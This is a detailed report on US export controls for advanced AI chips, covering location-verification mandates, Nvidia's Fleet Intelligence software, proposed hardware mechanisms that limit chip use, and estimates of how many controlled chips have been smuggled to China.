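A buyer that dislikes location checks would need another source of powerful chips. CSIS thinks designers in Europe and Israel could present themselves as neutral suppliers. But if they used TSMC or another factory that depends on US technology, the foreign direct product rule would bring their chips under US export law, and any chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090 would probably need the same location check.

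Chips designed and made in China are the more realistic alternative, but they are scarce. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that US policy would allow Chinese companies to buy just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also report that the H200 is generally thought to be better than Huawei's chips in software, performance per watt and the ability to link chips into large clusters. Foreign buyers of Huawei's chips also face a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export rules. These obstacles may shrink as Chinese production grows, so the threat to American sales is more serious in the long run than in the next year or two.

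Malaysia's case shows why it is hard to attribute buyers' decisions to chip tracking. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. At the time, no location requirement was in force, and it was uncertain whether Malaysia could get enough American chips. That July the government began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips, which suggests that it was willing to help control where they went.

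Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. The article also says Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia because of tighter US export controls. If customers in those countries now turn to Huawei, the halt in supply will be a more likely cause than a location check.

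Gulf governments have accepted demanding conditions in exchange for chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. BIS eased its wider controls on the UAE in July 2026, citing the country's support for US military operations and its status as a major defense partner. Scrutiny alone did not drive these buyers away, but they got something valuable in return. The proposed mandate promises no such benefit, so buyers might not accept the scrutiny it would bring.

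The opponents' best evidence comes from European purchases of fighter jets. CSIS points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have dropped or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35, partly because they worried about US control through its software. Rising costs and a desire for independence also influenced them. The comparison with chips is imperfect because Europe makes fighters that these countries could buy instead, but it offers its cloud companies no substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

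European cloud companies now face Nvidia's own location requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the rule will take effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. In early December 2026, the requirement was less than a week old, too new to have measurably affected orders.

### How Nvidia changed its position

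In May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Representative Bill Foster was already saying that much of the technology needed to track chips was built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

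Reber's article that August made an exception to its apparent rejection of tracking. He wrote that optional software features under the user's control, such as a smartphone's "find my phone" function, "are not hardware backdoors". By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated software of this kind. TRT World reported that it could estimate a chip's location and that installation would be optional. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence.

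Nvidia's trade association had called the mandated mechanisms potentially infeasible. Foster described Nvidia's views differently in an interview on November 12, 2026, the day Huang resigned. He said the company's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had not asked them why Nvidia was not already using such tools voluntarily to stop smuggling.

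Foster sponsors the bill, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. It is unclear which measures the representatives had in mind, since the bill accepts inspections and signed statements as well as signals. But Nvidia already had location software on the market, so its engineers plausibly thought a signal check was possible. That view is compatible with some of what the association said, because a company can object to a law requiring something it is able to build.

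Nvidia's announcement of November 30, 2026, made Fleet Intelligence compulsory only for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to limit which chips go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It backed legislation to give the new remote access rules a firm legal basis, although it had warned in July that regulating remote access could have "a material impact on our business". *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) contrasts the announcement with Nvidia's earlier assurance that it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

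Nvidia can say that it has kept that assurance, because customers will know the software is there. But software that customers must accept to keep buying is no longer optional, and Reber's distinction between acceptable software and a backdoor depended on its being optional. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published before the House committee vote, made a similar distinction. It accepted that companies may have commercial reasons to verify locations but argued that a government mandate would suggest that Washington controlled American AI technology. Nvidia's customers may see little difference between a commercial tool and a mandated one, since Nvidia says its tool will help them verify their chips for BIS audits.

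The announcement came the day before Huang was due to meet privately with House members, so political pressure probably explains much of it. It is weak evidence that Nvidia expects to lose no sales, but it suggests that the company considers the commercial risk tolerable, at least for this group of customers. A legal mandate might help Nvidia in one respect, because AMD and other competitors would have to impose checks too.

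Huang had also changed his account of smuggling by the time he addressed the Senate Banking Committee. He accepted that it had happened but insisted that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to any company that diverted them, and he promised to "get to the bottom of" it, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Nvidia has not endorsed the Chip Security Act, and its own requirement is much narrower than the Act's. As announced, Nvidia's requirement does not cover foreign universities, banks, telephone companies or resellers that are not neocloud providers. It might not have covered the Malaysian customer whose servers turned up in Shanghai; Gigabyte has not said what kind of company that customer was.

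## The case for chips that can limit their own use

A location check might have revealed that Gigabyte's servers had left Malaysia, but the servers would still have worked in Shanghai. Some researchers therefore consider location reporting too weak and want chips that enforce conditions themselves.

Most advocates of these use-limiting mechanisms work at universities and research institutes, including RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Representative Bill Foster also wants advanced chips to verify a license. The Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Department to require this.

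CNAS mainly wants to enforce export controls, while other advocates want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development anywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, describes expiring licenses as a "controllable pause button". The same hardware could serve both aims, so a buyer who accepts it for one has to consider the other.

### A question from BIS and two answers

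In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful AI models. It suggested that it could exempt chips with such a limit from the 3A090 and 4A090 controls. One example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with one another but exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside, in at least one direction. BIS also asked how much such products would cost, how soon they could reach the market and whether anyone would buy them.

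CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) appeared nine days before the extended comment deadline of January 17, 2024, which the Federal Register announced in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that controls applied only at the point of sale must cover many countries to work, which hurts American companies and alienates partners, and that smugglers evade them anyway. If chips could enforce conditions after the sale, BIS could aim its rules at particular users. CNAS noted that similar features are already common, such as the iPhone's block on installing unauthorized apps.

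RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues on January 18. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper examines two ways to limit a chip's use and the threats to them. The two methods are offline licensing and a "fixed set" of chips much like BIS's example. None of BIS's major chip rules since then has created the exemption.

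### How an offline license works

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a signed license for a set amount of computing. The license is "offline" because it can reach the chip by any route, even on a memory stick, so it also works in data centers with no outside connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that measures computing in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. One of his examples is a license for 10^15 cycles. For an H100 in a Malaysian data center, it would work like this:

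1. **Issue.** The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file containing that ID, a license number and the allowance of 10^15 cycles, and signs the file with its secret key.
2. **Checking.** The chip confirms that the signature is genuine, that the ID is its own, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. **Counting.** The chip permanently records the license number and starts deducting cycles from the allowance. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the license lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 556,000 seconds, or 6.4 days.
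4. **Renewal.** When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license in its memory. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute until it arrives.

RAND's version would slow the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). An H100 slowed that much would have a TPP of about 158, a tenth of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

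A regulator cannot tell from a license application that a chip has been smuggled. A shell company that ships an H100 from Malaysia to China could keep applying for licenses as if the chip were still in Malaysia. The regulator would need an inspection, a location check or a tip to know when to refuse. Once it knew, it could make the chip useless by refusing the license, without having to find the chip.

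The length of the license matters a great deal because each renewal can fail. If each license lasted 6.4 days, a data center with 8,000 chips would need about 456,000 licenses a year. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, it would have about 46 unwanted stoppages a year, and a large training job can stall when a single chip stops. Slowing the chip to 1 percent of its speed instead of stopping it would hardly help, because the other chips would have to wait for it. The owner could store ten licenses per chip to get through two months of disruption at the regulator, but a smuggler with the same stock could also use the chips for two months. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip that loses power also forfeits the rest of its current license, which is another drawback for honest owners.

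### What current chips can already do

Petrie's design requires a chip that runs only firmware signed by its maker, blocks rollbacks to older versions, and has memory that its owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. In principle, a firmware update could therefore add licensing to chips that customers already own. Smugglers would not want to install the update, so Petrie suggests requiring it for warranty coverage or for easier approval of future purchases.

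It is unclear whether the H100 has enough spare secure memory. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused write-once bits. If each license used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at 6.4 days per license. To make them last five years, the regulator would have to issue licenses lasting at least 18 days.

Companies already sell hardware with similar limits. Ansari compares RAND's design to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. In 2021, Nvidia limited some gaming cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. Within weeks, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. Petrie thinks licensing would be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But he warns that a single flawed release could let some owners escape the limit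 indefinitely.

Firmware offers limited protection against an owner who can take the hardware apart. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes stronger protection for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that each check for a valid license and control an essential part of the chip. Ansari estimates that each block would need up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. He suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to resist well-equipped attackers, but even at three times the size they would use only 1.5 percent of the transistors. The chip area they take up is therefore a weak objection, and a stronger one is the delay, since the blocks can only go into new designs.

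### Who signs the licenses

Whoever holds the signing key can decide whether a foreign data center works. In a trade dispute with Malaysia, for example, a US administration could stop renewing licenses there and shut down chips used by banks and hospitals that had done nothing wrong. Anyone who stole the key could issue licenses to smugglers.

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licenses. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide, because they would be reluctant to anger customers by refusing. He suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. If nine governments shared the power, six would have to sign, so it would take four refusals to shut down a chip. Requiring all nine to sign would give each government a veto.

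Ansari rates shared control of this kind "speculative", his lowest category. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who the signers would be or what would happen if one didn't answer. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates often cite as a model, inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent and cannot switch them off.

### Limiting the links between chips

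BIS's own example would leave each chip at full speed but make it hard to combine many of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. With a fixed set, each chip can communicate at high speed only with certain others, which are authorized before sale. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that tries to connect and refuses connections beyond a set number, which only a trusted authority can raise.

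A fixed set of chips needs no signed approval after the sale, so it gives no government a control it could misuse. However, chips in large clusters fail regularly, and the owner would need a secure way to replace them. An adjustable cap makes replacement easier but brings back the problem of who controls it.

Slow links between sets of chips hamper training because the sets must regularly share the corrections that each has calculated, called gradients. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 200 gigabytes of data, which takes 200 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second. If the sets compute for 10 seconds between exchanges, they spend 95 percent of their time waiting. The same links would barely slow a finished model's replies to users, because text takes up so little space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*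 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as an advantage, since the limit would restrict training while leaving ordinary use alone. However, a military could also run a finished model on such chips without difficulty.

The limit works only if training requires frequent exchanges, and researchers are finding ways to train with fewer. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers synchronized their machines once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the 200-second exchange would take about 8 percent of training time. He reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it was unclear whether these methods could produce models as good as the best.

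Faster chips would also weaken a limit based on the number of chips. A set of 256 H100s has a combined TPP of about 4.1 million. With B300s, the total is 13.8 million, above the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million.

No chip yet enforces the kind of limit BIS described, but the H100 already has hardware that encrypts its traffic with the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues think an enforceable limit would probably also need encryption on the direct links between chips, so that an authority could control connections by issuing or withholding keys. Nvidia advertises encryption on those links for its newer Blackwell chips.

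### Counting what a chip computes

A license measured in clock cycles counts a chip's idle time much like its busy time. A meter that counted arithmetic operations would measure how much computation the chip does. The chip would sign each reading with its own secret key, and a regulator could check the signature and add up the readings from many chips.

Regulators could use metering only for reporting, or they could tie it to a limit. Suppose a regulator wanted to keep 10,000 H100s from performing more than 10^26 operations in total, the level at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. It could allow each chip 10^22 operations. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 would reach that in about ten months. But the chips could reach the limit just as quickly by answering customers' questions, so the operation count alone would not show whether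 they had been used for training.

The H100 already counts operations, memory use and traffic on its links. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults. He thinks they might suit domestic rules for cooperative cloud companies. Exports to untrusted buyers would need counters that the owner can't alter, which require new chips or a secure device beside the chip.

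### A separate processor that enforces the rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding it to AI chips mainly to support international agreements. Two of the four authors worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which later commissioned further reports on the idea. One of these, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), examines FlexHEG's uses in international security.

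In this design, all instructions and data moving between the AI chip and the outside world pass through a second chip, called a guarantee processor. It checks them against a set of rules, keeps records that others can verify, and can block anything the rules forbid. Both chips sit inside an enclosure that detects intrusion. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable itself.

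Since the guarantee processor runs ordinary software, the authorities could change its rules without replacing the hardware. They might begin by having it count operations, then add a limit on connections, and later require several governments to approve any training run above a certain size. It could also compare what is in a chip's memory with the job its owner declared, which would help distinguish training from serving customers. The drawback of this flexibility is that a buyer cannot know in advance what rules the device will enforce.

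The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that there be no practical way around the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. A false alarm in the tamper detector could therefore destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They also concede that fully automatic compliance checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

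### How long the work would take

| Mechanism | Main thing still missing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware | The firmware, and proof that there is enough secure memory | 3 months for a prototype, 6 for a robust version, up to 12 to deploy (Petrie) |
| Offline licensing with hardened security | Protection against physical tampering | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) |
| Limits on links | A secure way to enforce the limit | Minor changes if inspectors monitor the site (Scher and Thiergart); "speculative" if the chip must enforce it alone (Ansari) |
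| Metering | Counters that the owner cannot alter | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to become widespread (Ansari, citing CNAS) |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Under 2 years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart); several years for high security (its designers) |

These figures are not fully independent, because Ansari's 2026 survey takes its range from the 2024 CNAS report, as does Petrie's estimate of two to four years for a hardware version of licensing. The CNAS report estimated how long leading chip companies would need to build adequate physical security if they worked on it seriously. Petrie calls his own firmware figures rough because he had no access to private details of any company's chips. Ansari based his ratings on published work and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He rates metering and hardware off-switches as technically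 plausible but without a working prototype.

The two estimates for link limits differ because they are based on different conditions. Scher and Thiergart assume an international agreement that lets inspectors enter data centers and watch the equipment, whereas a chip in an uncooperative country would have to protect itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also predicts that rules on data centers could be verified within a few years, given serious effort, but one of its schemes requires special hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides trust.

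If chip companies started in December 2026 and CNAS's range is right, secure designs would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Allowing four more years for the new chips to become widespread moves the date to between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China may make enough of its own chips that American limits matter less. CNAS therefore proposes proceeding in stages, starting with firmware licenses on exports to places with a high risk of diversion. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly recommends staggered deadlines, since some mechanisms could use existing chip features and others may need years of research.

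### Whether limited chips could be sold more widely

Companies have little reason to build these features unless they get something in return. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to promise in advance that they will have access to foreign markets. The department could agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, if companies added specified security features. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) repeated the idea, proposing a defined list of features that would protect exported chips from new restrictions.

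O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, and think governments would need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before rolling back existing controls. But they think the mechanisms might at least keep controls from spreading to more countries. The November 2026 rule could have tried this in Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries, but it exempts buyers according to where their company is based, regardless of the chips' features. In January 2026, BIS had opened the way for H200 sales to China without asking for any use-limiting feature. Neither decision gave Nvidia a commercial reason to develop one.

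The risk of tampering also makes the bargain hardest to strike in China, where it would be most valuable. CNAS thinks chips that permanently show signs of tampering could be enough if inspectors can visit occasionally. That might work in Malaysia. In China, the government controls inspections, so the chip would have to resist tampering on its own, possibly against an owner with help from the state. Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about someone introducing a weakness into a whole production run. He quotes RAND researchers, who said in 2024 that more research was needed before such mechanisms could be secure in an adversary's hands.

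Foreign buyers may refuse limited chips even if the engineering works. The H20 offers some evidence about what they will accept. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers although it was much weaker than the H100, but China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that someone could track the chip or shut it down from abroad. A fixed set resembles the H20, because the buyer knows the limit when buying and nobody can tighten it later. An offline license or a FlexHEG device gives a foreign authority lasting control over the chip, so it would probably appeal mainly to buyers who could not get comparable chips any other way.

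## How many controlled chips reach China

Whether any of these mechanisms is worth adopting depends partly on how many chips are smuggled. Nobody has a count, partly because BIS keeps no registry of chips. Researchers instead use the cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered to estimate how many others there are. Their central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands of chips, while Nvidia, citing the court cases, says the amount is negligible.

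### Three estimates with a common root

CNAS (2025) estimates that 140,000 controlled chips reached China in 2024, a figure that supporters of the Chip Security Act quote. This is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and it warns that the result extrapolates from known cases instead of adding up confirmed ones.

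*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's AI computing power, reuses this method and gives the inputs. There were probably between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric means of the two ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, gives about 118,000 chips, not far from CNAS's figure. The sales range is the weakest input, because its upper end is nearly 60 times its lower end.

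Both ranges come from investigative reporting. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Several shops may have been offering the same chips, and some may have had none to sell. But reporters would probably have missed companies that quietly arranged their own imports.

Epoch AI reasoned that every smuggled chip must be diverted from its lawful route and sold in China, so it estimated the number of chips at each step and combined the results. The resale estimate follows CNAS's method, with an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The diversion estimate starts from publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling.

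That last step matters most. Epoch AI's median guess, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and reporters detect 25 percent of diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Total smuggling would be 1.25 times the known amount if the true rate is 80 percent, and ten times the known amount if it is 10 percent. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender once also exposes the earlier shipments.

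Epoch AI states its results in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. Through the end of 2025, the diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the resale method gives a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because ranges this wide were almost certain to overlap.

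CSET, the Georgetown research center, uses another number. Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate of over 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is close to two published figures. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 actual chips. Tavenner's figure is more likely Epoch AI's, because she writes of chips and the CSET researcher she interviews mentions Epoch AI's model but not ChinaTalk's.

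| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent. Zakaria projected his 2025 figure from CNAS's figure for 2024, and half of Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's assumptions about dealers, so a mistake in those assumptions would affect all of them. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. It also stops at the end of 2025, so it excludes the smuggling that prosecutors allege took place in 2026.

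### What the known cases add up to

The cases on Epoch AI's list involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, the Super Micro prosecution and the allegations about Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90 percent of the total. The total therefore depends heavily on how accurate the claims in those two cases are.

US prosecutors allege that people linked to Super Micro sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* names the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI data centers in Thailand. The defendants allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors say in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but they trace only $510 million worth there, in April and May 2025. The Vanguard USA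 reports that one broker has pleaded guilty.

Other cases are much smaller:

| Case | Reported scale | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and OBON | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea; the charges against others are allegations |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first could not find | Nothing proved; the Justice Department is investigating |
| Greg Lui | Servers with $300 million of AI chips | An arrest and charges |
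| Hao Global | $160 million | A plea deal, covering 1,776 chips thought to have reached China |
| Taiwanese network | 74 servers, worth nearly $40 million | Nine indictments; the case is in court |

The dollar values can overstate how many chips reach China because they may include goods that never arrived. In the Hao Global case, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, the smugglers allegedly labeled H100s and H200s with the name of a made-up company and declared them as generic computer parts. Officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*.

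A stricter count would leave out Megaspeed and, of the Super Micro servers, include only the $510 million worth that the indictment traces to China. By a rough calculation, that reduces Epoch AI's list from 282,000 to about 60,000 H100-equivalents, some of which still come from unproved allegations. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea deal are a small fraction of that. But if they were H100s, as Epoch AI lists them, their combined TPP was about 28 million, more than twice what BIS now lets a foreign data center rent to restricted companies without a license.

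The Taiwanese case shows that even a modest smuggling scheme takes a lot of work. Prosecutors allege that the group got Nvidia's approval to sell 130 servers to a local company that had neither the space nor the money for them. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report, says 74 of the servers allegedly went to China and Taiwan's Coast Guard seized the other 56 in May 2026. The first batch was allegedly kept in a Taiwanese data center for a while, to make it look as if it would stay there, then shipped through Japan and Hong Kong, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*.

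Prosecutors charged the nine defendants with offenses such as forgery and breach of trust, because Taiwan had no law against the export itself. One defendant is an Nvidia manager, and Nvidia says its investigation found no sign that he knew of the plan. The 74 servers contained about 600 chips if each held eight. It would take almost 800 schemes of that size to reach Epoch AI's median estimate, so the higher estimates are plausible only if some operations are far larger, as prosecutors say the Super Micro one was.

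### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia checked, it cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had found the other 50,000 in separate warehouses, but it would not say how many servers it saw there or when Megaspeed would install them. Epoch AI therefore models the number of diverted chips as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

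Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating, The Korea Times reports. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Singapore's authorities questioned Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, and took her passport, but returned it in February 2026 after deciding they lacked the evidence to charge her.

Coverage of Megaspeed often cites larger sums, but these measure its purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia at $4.6 billion and says its hidden owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports this as $4.6 billion of chips "migrating to China", which C4ADS did not find. Reuters has since seen Megaspeed contracts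 for $13.3 billion of equipment, some with a subsidiary of Alibaba. The contracts do not show any hardware arriving in China, according to Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд*.

Firmer evidence comes from the Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, where Bloomberg found Gigabyte's hardware. A company there had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a bank loan, and the loan documents included the rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that another company there described a second Blackwell server in its own loan papers. It is unclear how the rack got from Gigabyte's customer to Shanghai, and the loan papers do not establish that Megaspeed was involved.

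### What trade records can and cannot count

C4ADS also looked for smuggled chips in Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers bundled the chips into much larger contracts with obscure suppliers. C4ADS identified another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

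Together these come to about $15 million, less than one percent of the amount in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its count is almost certainly too low because it included only chips named explicitly in the documents, which would leave out any that a smuggler declared as "computer parts". The study is therefore useful for showing who buys the chips and by what routes, but of little use for estimating the total.

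Trade records give a cruder and far larger estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have less reason than exporters to hide the chips, because selling them is legal inside China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers priced at about $31,000 per chip, as in the Super Micro case, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

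That assumption is very uncertain, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port and each customs office assigns them to a different partner, and because not every server contains a controlled chip. But the comparison doesn't depend on how many dealers a reporter could find, which makes it a useful check on the models. It is also in line with a Bloomberg report, cited by Engadget, that US officials think smugglers have already taken at least 115,000 restricted chips to China.

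### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that the published weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Before a developer trains a model, software fills its weights with random-looking values generated from a single number called a seed. The GPU divides this work among many parallel threads. The division depends on the GPU's number of processing units, which is 132 in an H100, 148 in a B200 or B300, and 152 in a GB200 or GB300. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81, so the same numbers land in different places.

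Training changes most of the starting values, but some stay the same, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values, then tested the matches on weights he had kept out of the search.

He also ran the software on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, and an H100 could not. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). On 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method gave the right answer every time. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* notes that outsiders have not yet repeated all the tests on physical chips, though the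 code is public for some of the models.

An AMD chip with some of its units switched off can reproduce the Blackwell layouts. DePue used finer numerical details to rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The method also cannot distinguish between chips with the same layout. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023, yet an H100 reproduced V3's values perfectly. An older model's trace is therefore weak evidence of whether its developer broke the rules. A Blackwell trace is stronger evidence, because nobody has reported a license to send those chips to any of the four companies.

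Even so, it does not show smuggling. The developer might have rented chips in Malaysia over a network, which was widely understood to be legal when the companies built these models. The developer could also have created the starting values on one machine and trained the model on others. DePue's group wrote that the findings do not establish where the chips were or whether anyone violated export controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

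The evidence about where the chips were comes from unnamed people. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips first installed in data centers in other countries. According to the report, smugglers took the servers apart after they passed inspection and shipped them to China. A senior US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If those accounts are right, DeepSeek's Blackwell trace came from smuggled chips, but this can't be confirmed from the weights.

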